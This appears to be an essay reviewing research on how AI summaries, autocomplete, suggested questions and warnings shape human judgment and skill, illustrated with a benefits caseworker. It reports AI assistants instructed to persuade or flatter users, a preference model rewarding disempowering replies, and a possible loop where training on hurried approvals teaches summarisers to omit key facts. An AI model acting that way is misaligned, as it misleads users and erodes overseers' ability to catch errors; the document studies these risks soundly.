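The list's weaker effect suggests that writing alongside the AI has an effect beyond that of the arguments it supplies. Williams-Ceci and colleagues think that people partly absorb a view by writing it. People might adjust their opinion to match their essay, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or just have one side's arguments fresh in mind. The experiments were not designed to distinguish these explanations. The comparison also does not isolate the act of writing, because the list came before the essay, while the suggestions came during it, when each was relevant to the sentence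 being written.

About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, but their attitudes shifted too, which seems to conflict with the idea that people persuade themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that just seeing the suggestions may therefore be enough to shift attitudes. This is less certain than the main result because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group in other ways. They could also have restated a suggested argument in their own words.

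Naaman, the senior author, worries that many people using one biased model could tip an election, and told Science News that 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania would be enough. The model would have to lean consistently one way, as the experimental assistant did when instructed to. An ordinary assistant may lean less, or differently from topic to topic. The researchers measured attitudes only shortly after the writing task, and it isn't known whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use.

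For the caseworker, the nearest equivalent is the drafted reason, "the claimant failed to declare earnings within the required period". Changing "failed to declare" to "declared late" would improve the letter, but it might not undo the effect of having read the draft, judging by the participants who accepted no suggestions. But the caseworker has a file of facts, while the participants were giving opinions on questions that facts alone don't settle.

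### Suggested questions

Many AI tools also suggest what to ask next. Under the summary, the caseworker might find three buttons, none of which leads to the hospital stay: "How large is the overpayment?", "Has the claimant reported late before?" and "Do the two employer statements agree?"

The experiments on summaries and autocomplete did not include suggested questions, so their results apply here only by inference. A suggested question asserts nothing and adds no words to the caseworker's own text, so it lacks one of the ways autocomplete may influence people. Its effect seems closer to that of a summary that omits information. If the caseworker has ten minutes and each of three suggested questions takes three, the questions use nearly all of the time, and the caseworker never reads what they leave out. The same questions would do much less harm if the caseworker had an hour.

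Questions can also widen what a person considers. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, a paper on chatbots for forming opinions, describes ArgueTutor as a system that points out sentences in a user's own text that need better logic. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, suggest that a chatbot giving personal advice could ask questions that help people reason through their situation, instead of immediately taking their side. In the benefits office, a button that read "What might explain the delay?" could lead straight to the doctor's letter. The office could run a paired-frame test with an unusually clear outcome by randomly giving caseworkers different sets of questions and counting how many find the letter.

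### Why some warnings work and others don't

Readers often can't tell from a text that an AI wrote it. Akpinar and colleagues showed research abstracts to 69 people with expertise in machine learning. They could not reliably distinguish human-written abstracts from ones a small language model had written or edited, though they were confident they could. A label would at least give readers that information.

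Knowing that a message comes from an AI does not seem to make it less influential. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among people who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI. Nearly 98% of the second group remembered the label, so they hadn't overlooked it. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion, according to the paper's full title.

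Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of that kind in a study of 3,208 Americans. The warning stated that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present information selectively. Participants then discussed a political issue with a model that the researchers had instructed to persuade them. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by about 48%. On average, people without a warning moved about 8 points out of 100, and the warning reduced this by about 2 points, a smaller share than 48% because the two calculations weight topics differently. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear further difference.

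In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Telling participants beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their own party reduced its influence by 28%.

Two other warnings failed. In the second autocomplete experiment, telling participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The other warning was about sycophancy, AI systems' tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. A banner stayed on screen throughout, and in two groups it warned that the chatbot might agree with them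 even when they were wrong. These groups trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were not reliably less convinced that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

This second failure doesn't rule out a useful effect. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be worth having, and the data are compatible with reductions of up to about 0.2 in people's belief that they were in the right. Everyone also talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much the chatbot had influenced them in the first place. The autocomplete experiment could also have missed a small reduction, since it divided 1,097 people among several groups.

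Even so, the contrast with the successful warnings probably needs an explanation. Bluntness doesn't explain it. Naaman told Scientific American that the team had told people to be careful because the AI was going to be biased, "and nothing helped". Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning has to appear alongside the suggestions, but the sycophancy banner was visible for the whole conversation, and that wasn't enough.

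A more promising explanation is that the warnings worked where people had something to argue with. In a political conversation, the chatbot argues against the person's view and the person can reply. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared the transcripts and found that people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they had stopped engaging. Autocomplete doesn't present an argument to answer, because the suggestion appears as the next part of the writer's own sentence. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user, and few people argue with someone who agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people who saw their banner felt just as understood and cared for, and flattery may work through those feelings. The explanation fits all four results, but it is a conjecture because none of these studies gave the same warning for tasks with and without something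 to argue with.

Warnings about mistakes, as opposed to motives, can help when people can check the answer themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of cells and could see which colour was more common. After classifying 60 patterns with a biased AI, they classified 25 more alone, which tested whether they had picked up its bias. A general warning about errors and bias made them less likely to do so. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time also protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. The protection was limited even in this easy task, and people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it.

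A warning can reduce an AI's influence without improving people's judgment. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists. Among people who began with a strong misconception, 34% abandoned it completely if they had seen no warning, and 22% if they had seen the strongest one. The warning reduced the AI's influence but left more people with a belief that most economists consider false. Orchinik and Rand's political questions had no agreed answers, so we can't tell from their result whether the warned participants judged better or only moved less. If a warning made people discount everything an AI tells them, the benefits office would disregard good summaries along with bad ones.

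It also matters whether a warning is true. Orchinik and Rand could say that a model may have instructions to persuade, because theirs did. Most summarising tools have no such instructions. The usual alternative, a line saying that the AI can make mistakes, resembles a disclaimer that left people just as open to influence in the autocomplete research. If the benefits office measured what its summaries leave out and found that they often omit medical letters, it could truthfully tell caseworkers so. As in the cell task, caseworkers would then have something to look for and a document to find it in, but the warning wouldn't help with omissions the office hadn't discovered.

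## Does the ability to interpret fade when AI does the interpreting?

Most experiments on AI summaries and suggested wording last a single sitting, but a caseworker may use the same tool every day for years. If the tool does the reading, asking and reasoning each time, the caseworker might slowly lose the ability to do these things alone through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. An office that relies on the caseworker to catch the tool's mistakes would then have a weaker check each year, and the log wouldn't show the decline.

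### How the practice could disappear

The process would take six steps, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Step | In the benefits office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries replace reading | The caseworker stops opening the file | Surveys in which workers report making less effort |
| Suggested questions replace deciding what to ask | The caseworker clicks "How large is the overpayment?" | Conjecture |
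| Drafts replace finding reasons | The caseworker edits a reason instead of thinking of one | Research in which people change AI-written text very little |
| The ability weakens | Given only the file, the caseworker misses more than before | Experiments and hospital data, with mixed results |
| Managers set workloads for approving | The daily target leaves no time to read files | Conjecture, though the incentive is obvious |
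| Approvals train the next system | Summaries that people approve quickly become more common | Developers do train on human ratings, but the effect is conjecture |

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which office workers and other professionals who often used generative AI reported less mental effort. They described a shift from "doing" tasks to "overseeing" them. The paper adds that people often accept AI-written text with few changes instead of forming their own arguments. Less effort doesn't have to mean less ability, since some of the effort saved is drudgery.

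The workload step could make the earlier steps hard to reverse. Suppose the caseworker needs 17 minutes to read a file and four to decide and record the result. That allows 20 cases in a seven-hour day. Replacing the file with a summary that takes one minute to read would allow 84. If the office kept the target at 20, the caseworker would have more than five hours left for difficult files. If it raised the target to 60, each case would get seven minutes, and even a caseworker who wanted to stay in practice would not have time to read the files.

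Losing the ability to interpret could also make people rely on AI more. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students. They proposed a "cognitive debt cycle", in which delegating work to AI weakens students' ability to do it alone, so they delegate more. A single survey can't establish that order, because students who find a subject hard may delegate more from the start.

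### The irony of automation

This worry is older than generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and awareness of what is going on, which leaves them poorly prepared to step in when they are most needed.

A caseworker who decides 20 cases a day using AI recommendations that are wrong 10% of the time meets two errors a day. If the error rate falls to one in 1,000, the caseworker meets one error every ten working weeks and may not recognise it. But even if the caseworker then caught no errors, only one case in 1,000 would be wrong. The irony therefore matters most when the remaining errors are very serious or when many arrive at once, such as after a rule change that the AI handles badly.

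*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone overseeing an agent has to simultaneously pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions, check its accuracy and foresee the consequences. The agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. People tire of this and stop looking closely at what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

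This argument combines fatigue with deskilling, which need different remedies. A break helps a tired reviewer recover, but it doesn't help one who has forgotten how to read a file. Mitchell and colleagues have a strong case on fatigue and attention, which decades of research on automation support. Their case on lost skill is weaker because it draws partly on studies of people who used AI as an aid in their own work, which differs from approving an agent's actions.

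They also describe a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. A tired reviewer might approve a plan because it reads well, when a rested one would question it. If the developer counts careless approvals as success along with careful ones, training could unintentionally favour confident summaries and oversimplified, easily skimmed plans, which would make reviewers less careful still. In the benefits office, the caseworker stops to think when a summary mentions the hospital stay but immediately approves one that omits it, so a supplier that trained its system on quick approvals would be teaching it to leave out hospital stays.

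Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" loop and don't present a case of it happening. The loop also depends on how developers train their systems. The paper notes that developers increasingly use feedback from other AI systems, and argues that this makes human correction even less dependable. But AI feedback would also weaken this loop, because approvals from tired people would count for less.

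### Ten minutes of help

The strongest evidence that AI help can lower unaided performance comes from three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

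The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which probably inflated this gap. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers.

The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI was available. Among the 585 people analyzed, those who had been given AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. The gap was much smaller than in the first experiment but still unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily have been due to chance.

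The third experiment is closest to the caseworker's job because it tested reading comprehension, using practice questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. After five questions with AI, people got 76% of the next three right without it, compared with 89% for people who had worked alone. They also skipped 8%, compared with 1%. In all three experiments, the extra skipping equals about half of the gap in correct answers, so giving up can explain at most about half of that gap. The rest is wrong answers.

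People are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in ten minutes. More likely, those working alone had warmed up on the earlier problems, while many of those with AI had copied answers. Some may also have resented losing the assistant halfway through, and they had little reason to persist because their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. These explanations all concern practice and willingness in the moment, and none requires a lasting loss of ability. The researchers did not test anyone hours or days later.

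How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the people who had AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, although the groups had performed similarly on the easy fraction problems at the start.

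Longer studies in education suggest the same. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised maths with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained.

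These students were learning something for the first time. A new caseworker who starts with AI summaries is in a similar position and might never learn to read a file well. Ke and colleagues, writing about medical training, call this "never-skilling". The evidence from students is less relevant to a caseworker with ten years' experience, who already has the skill.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

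The best-known study of experienced professionals is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before and after the system was introduced. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

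The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out. The same doctors may have been busier after AI was introduced, since the data contain 795 examinations from before the introduction and 1,382 from a period of similar length after it, counting those with AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, but these are rare enough that a modest decline would be hard to see. In reply to letters by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating". Sánchez likewise treats it as an early signal that does not establish a lasting loss.

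A larger study in Norway found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
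|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the less experienced doctors, the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. The paper cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the image when AI was marking it, as if waiting for the marker to appear. A doctor used to waiting could learn to search again fairly quickly.

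Other explanations could also reconcile the two studies. AI did not raise detection among the experienced Norwegian doctors, so perhaps they relied on it too little for their own skill to fade. Their results are also compatible with a decline of about five percentage points, close to the six in Poland. Trainees usually improve with experience, so the lack of change among the less experienced doctors could conceal some harm. Only a comparison group that never used AI could have ruled this out. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. A published letter, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but learning over time could conceal harm there too.

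If deskilling is real, it would also make AI's benefit look larger than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in the comparison groups used AI on other days, and this made them worse without it, part of that gain would only offset a loss that AI had caused.

### Missed errors and brain activity

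*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes an earlier finding that people came to rely more on AI that gave direct answers than on AI that supported deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article doesn't give the size of the effect. It also doesn't show whether people had lost ability or trusted the AI too much, because the AI was still present when they missed the errors. Someone who trusts a system may look less hard but still be able to find the error if asked, though missing it would still harm the claimant.

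The most widely discussed study is much weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session in which the ChatGPT users wrote without help, and some of the differences persisted. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt".

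Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. The original researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical analyses on the EEG data and did not make clear how they corrected for so many. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Weaker connectivity may reflect a different strategy or lower motivation, and in one frequency band the ChatGPT group appeared more engaged than people without tools.

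People remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they pasted, which is enough to explain the trouble with quoting without assuming that ability declined. The fourth session doesn't isolate a lasting effect either, because everyone wrote on topics they had already met, and no group kept the same tool for comparison. The study is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT writes much of it, but very little evidence that they become worse at writing one.

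### Disempowerment in real conversations

None of these studies shows how often people hand over their judgment in everyday life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that those people hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't true to their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values. The study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone went on to believe or do.

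Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor, not as disempowerment. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some people asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send them unchanged. A few people later regretted sending AI-drafted messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

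People gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer and can help to train a chatbot. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, it sometimes rated the more disempowering one higher. This is the closest thing to evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' feedback loop, since it suggests that approval can reward responses that weaken a person's judgment. However, the raters were ordinary users, not tired reviewers, and Sharma and colleagues did not show that these ratings had made later models worse.

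Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been handing over more of their judgment, or the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. The study did not measure anyone's abilities, and it distinguishes disempowerment from deskilling. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no worse off. The study treats losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. By that definition, losing the ability to read a file would disempower a caseworker who has to find out what happened to a claimant.

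### From individuals to societies

According to Sharma and colleagues' summary, Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI will outcompete people in more and more roles in the economy, culture and other systems that society depends on. As people become less central to these systems, they will be less able to keep them in line with human values, and humanity could lose much of its influence without any sudden takeover.

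Later papers have mostly built on this idea. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If members of those teams hand over their judgment but the teams still outperform people working alone, more of the important work will reflect values that nobody in the team holds. Liu and colleagues present their experiments as "cognitive evidence" for gradual disempowerment. This overstates their results, since copying answers to fraction problems for ten minutes is weak evidence about who will control an economy.

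The two claims are also more separate than this suggests. People could lose influence with all their skills intact if employers and governments no longer needed their work. They could also keep their influence after losing many skills, just as a business owner doesn't need to understand the company's tax return, provided the accountant is loyal and somebody can tell if they aren't. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to others isn't necessarily harmful. But keeping influence does depend on skill when people have to notice that something has gone wrong. A legislature can correct a rule that strips hospital patients of their benefits only if somebody notices the problem, and perhaps nobody will if every caseworker reads only summaries about lateness.

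### Writing, calculators and search engines

People have benefited before from handing skills such as long division over to tools. Van de Sande and colleagues apply this reasoning to the Polish endoscopists. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, which the researchers call skill reallocation. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame may spend more on exposing hidden areas of the bowel and judging what a growth is. The researchers compare this to calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

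The caseworker could gain in the same way. If the AI collected the dates and sums, the caseworker could telephone the claimant, or consider whether two weeks out of hospital gave the claimant enough time to report the earnings. That is harder and more valuable interpretation than finding a date in a letter. But the office would have to allow the saved time to be spent this way, and a target of 60 cases a day would prevent that.

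Mitchell and colleagues offer three replies to the view that people will adapt. First, they argue that authorising an agent's actions is a heavier mental load than evaluating a search engine's results. Second, they say reports of declining attention and thinking are already appearing, but this relies partly on the EEG study, whose evidence is weak. Third, they argue that AI is changing too fast for people to adapt. That may be true, but some of the changes make AI more accurate, which leaves fewer errors for people to catch.

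A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a calculator's user still decides which sum to do, whereas an AI summary partly determines what the case is about. People were supposed to use the time saved to work that out themselves. The essay study offers weak evidence that this difference matters, with only 18 people in each group. People who used a search engine still had to choose and read their sources, and they quoted from their own essays about as well as people with no tools, while the ChatGPT group did worse.

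Tools also differ in whether checking them requires the skill they replace. Calculators are so reliable that someone who can't do long division rarely suffers for it. But to find what a summary has left out, the caseworker has to read the file and recognise what matters, which is the skill the summary replaces. Similarly, Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly check a marked spot on an image, but that checking an AI's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly.

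Beginners complicate the comparison further. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions and reading comprehension look easy to delegate but are steps towards algebra and critical reasoning. Experienced caseworkers can move on to harder questions because years of reading files taught them what usually matters, but a new caseworker may not know which questions those are. So the adaptation argument holds for many skills, including some that caseworkers use every day, but it is least convincing for noticing what an account of a case omits, because people will need that skill as long as summaries leave out things that matter.

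### What a decisive study would need

Liu and colleagues call for experiments that follow people over many sessions. An experiment would have to last a year or more and use real work to find out whether the ability to interpret fades. Caseworkers in the same office share habits and targets, so a benefits agency could randomly assign whole offices to one of three arrangements. Some offices would work without AI summaries. Others would have summaries and higher targets to match. The rest would have summaries but keep the old targets, so caseworkers could spend the saved time on difficult files.

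Before the start and every few months afterwards, all caseworkers would get complete files with no AI help. They would list the issues and options they saw, then decide. Some files would contain a fact that changes the right decision, such as a hospital stay. If caseworkers found 60% of these facts at the start, detecting a fall to 50% would take almost 400 test files in each arrangement, and more in practice because each caseworker would do several files. The agency would also need to analyse the results of new and experienced staff separately.

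Rewarding accuracy on a random half of the tests would help to separate ability from effort. If the decline disappeared on the rewarded tests, caseworkers would still have the skill but would have stopped using it. Taking the AI away for a month and testing again would show whether a loss was temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect. If scores fell only in the offices with higher targets, the workload would be the more likely cause, and regular unassisted practice would help little unless the targets changed too. If skill reallocation were the cause, caseworkers with time to spare would get worse at finding dates and better at deciding hard cases, so the study would need to score the two skills separately.

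Testing the feedback loop would require a separate experiment, with the software supplier's help. The supplier could train one version of the summariser on approvals from rested caseworkers who had read the file, and another on approvals given at the end of busy days. It could then run both versions on the same new files and count how often each left out the doctor's letter.

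## Which interface designs help people judge for themselves?

An office can change what its caseworkers see without first knowing whether skills fade. A common first step is to have the AI explain its recommendation so that people can spot faulty reasoning. Explanations have a poor record of helping people do this, and researchers have tried several other designs.

### Why explanations often fail

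*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites research with 731 people in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, if an AI tells a caseworker that a claimant reported earnings six weeks late, the caseworker can check this in seconds by comparing two dates. But if it says the claimant had no good reason for the delay, the caseworker has to read the file to check, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

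More detail can also just make people agree with the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed 67.8% of correct advice with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest. But they overrode less of the wrong advice with the richest display, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. The AI was right about three quarters of the time, so the extra agreement raised accuracy from roughly 62% to 67%, which is still below the 75% people would have scored by approving everything.

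An explanation can also be correct at every step and still leave out the hospital stay.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before or while they see the AI's output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. In the study, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

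When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary explanations and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary explanations and 27% of the time with the forcing designs. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another.

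Across all the meals, however, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as with ordinary explanations (56%). People with forcing must therefore have done somewhat worse when the AI was right, which offset most of what they gained when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, based mainly on correlations in which people who liked and trusted a system less did better when it was wrong. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations but did not clearly like them less (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5). The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. For everyone else, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.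 Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

*AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A trial published in November 2026 tested forcing with medical staff and an AI that got steadily worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, recruited 48 people (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians). Each person classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but in the trial it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of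 the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half recorded their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers predicted that recording an answer first would help people override the AI's errors, but it did not improve accuracy. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81.45% in the first block of ten to 58.33% in the last. In the last block, people who recorded their own answer first scored 52.08%, compared with 64.58% for people who saw the AI's recommendation first.

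Some participants answered before seeing the AI's recommendations, and the accuracy of these first answers did not reliably change from block to block. After the first block, these participants changed enough right answers to wrong ones that they would have been more accurate if they had ignored the AI.

The 12.5-point gap in the last block is weak evidence that recording an answer first does harm. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the gap in that block alone is compatible with anything from a 2-point benefit to a loss of about 27 points. However, the pattern across all four blocks differed between the groups by more than chance would easily explain.

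Only six people (12.5%) reported the AI's decline without being asked, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively attribute the result to people doubting themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own classifications had clearly dropped by the third block, although they were no less accurate. Trust in the AI had clearly dropped only by the fourth. People had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. This is plausible, but the difference in timing could come partly from the measurements. People rated their confidence after every sound and their trust only after every fifth, and the trust ratings varied more, so a decline in trust would take longer to detect.

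The trial has other limits. Participants had no patient to examine and no vital signs, and nearly half had no professional experience. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed to the results. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and the pictures were mismatched, so the two effects can't be separated. Real systems may fail in ways that are harder to notice.

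The result seems to conflict with the experiments in which quiz teams and face-matchers who answered first were hard to mislead. The difference may come from how sure people felt of their first answer. A faint murmur is easy to doubt once a machine's answer differs. A caseworker who has read that the claimant spent four weeks in hospital can cite that fact to support their own judgment, though nobody has tested whether this helps.

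Another option is to keep people's first answers instead of asking them to revise them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting human and AI judgments independently and then combining them. In the benefits office, a second caseworker could look at every case where the first caseworker and the AI disagreed. But the first caseworker would have to read the whole file, so the summary would save no time.

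### Asking for a reason

Making people write down why they accept a suggestion has better recent support. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students on a data science course draft a short research proposal, then gave each of them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the others recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results and an unsuitable structure. The 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason each time.

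Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% against 81%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. If rejecting a sound suggestion is as bad as accepting a flawed one, the break-even formula for review is e > f / (h + f). By this formula, students who didn't write reasons would improve on accepting everything only if more than 35% of suggestions were flawed. For students who did, the threshold is 19%.

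Writing reasons took longer. Among students who did not simply accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five with them. Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "worth adding", and some repeated the AI's own argument for the change. It is unclear from the trial whether writing reasons made students think or whether slowing down was enough.

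The irrelevant data source and the unsuitable structure most resemble a bad framing, because people can see what is wrong with them only if they know what the proposal is for. Students who wrote reasons rejected both more often, but many called the change unnecessary without identifying the problem. The caseworker in the benefits office would have an even harder task, because an omitted hospital stay isn't on the screen to be rejected.

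### Summaries that link to their sources

A summary can link each sentence to the passage behind it. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of this kind for people without legal training who need to understand a court judgment. The tool presents the case as a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning and a table of which evidence the court accepted. Clicking an icon beside an item opens the judgment at the relevant paragraph, with the surrounding text visible.

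Sixteen people read two 14-page theft judgments, one with the tool and one as an ordinary PDF. With the tool, they finished in 10.4 minutes on average instead of 14.7 and found the work less demanding. They also rated their understanding higher, at 5.45 out of 7 compared with 3.95. They scored 8.81 out of 10 on a comprehension test with the tool and 7.75 without it, but that difference could be due to chance. The tool may therefore have increased people's sense of understanding more than their actual understanding, but the study was too small to tell.

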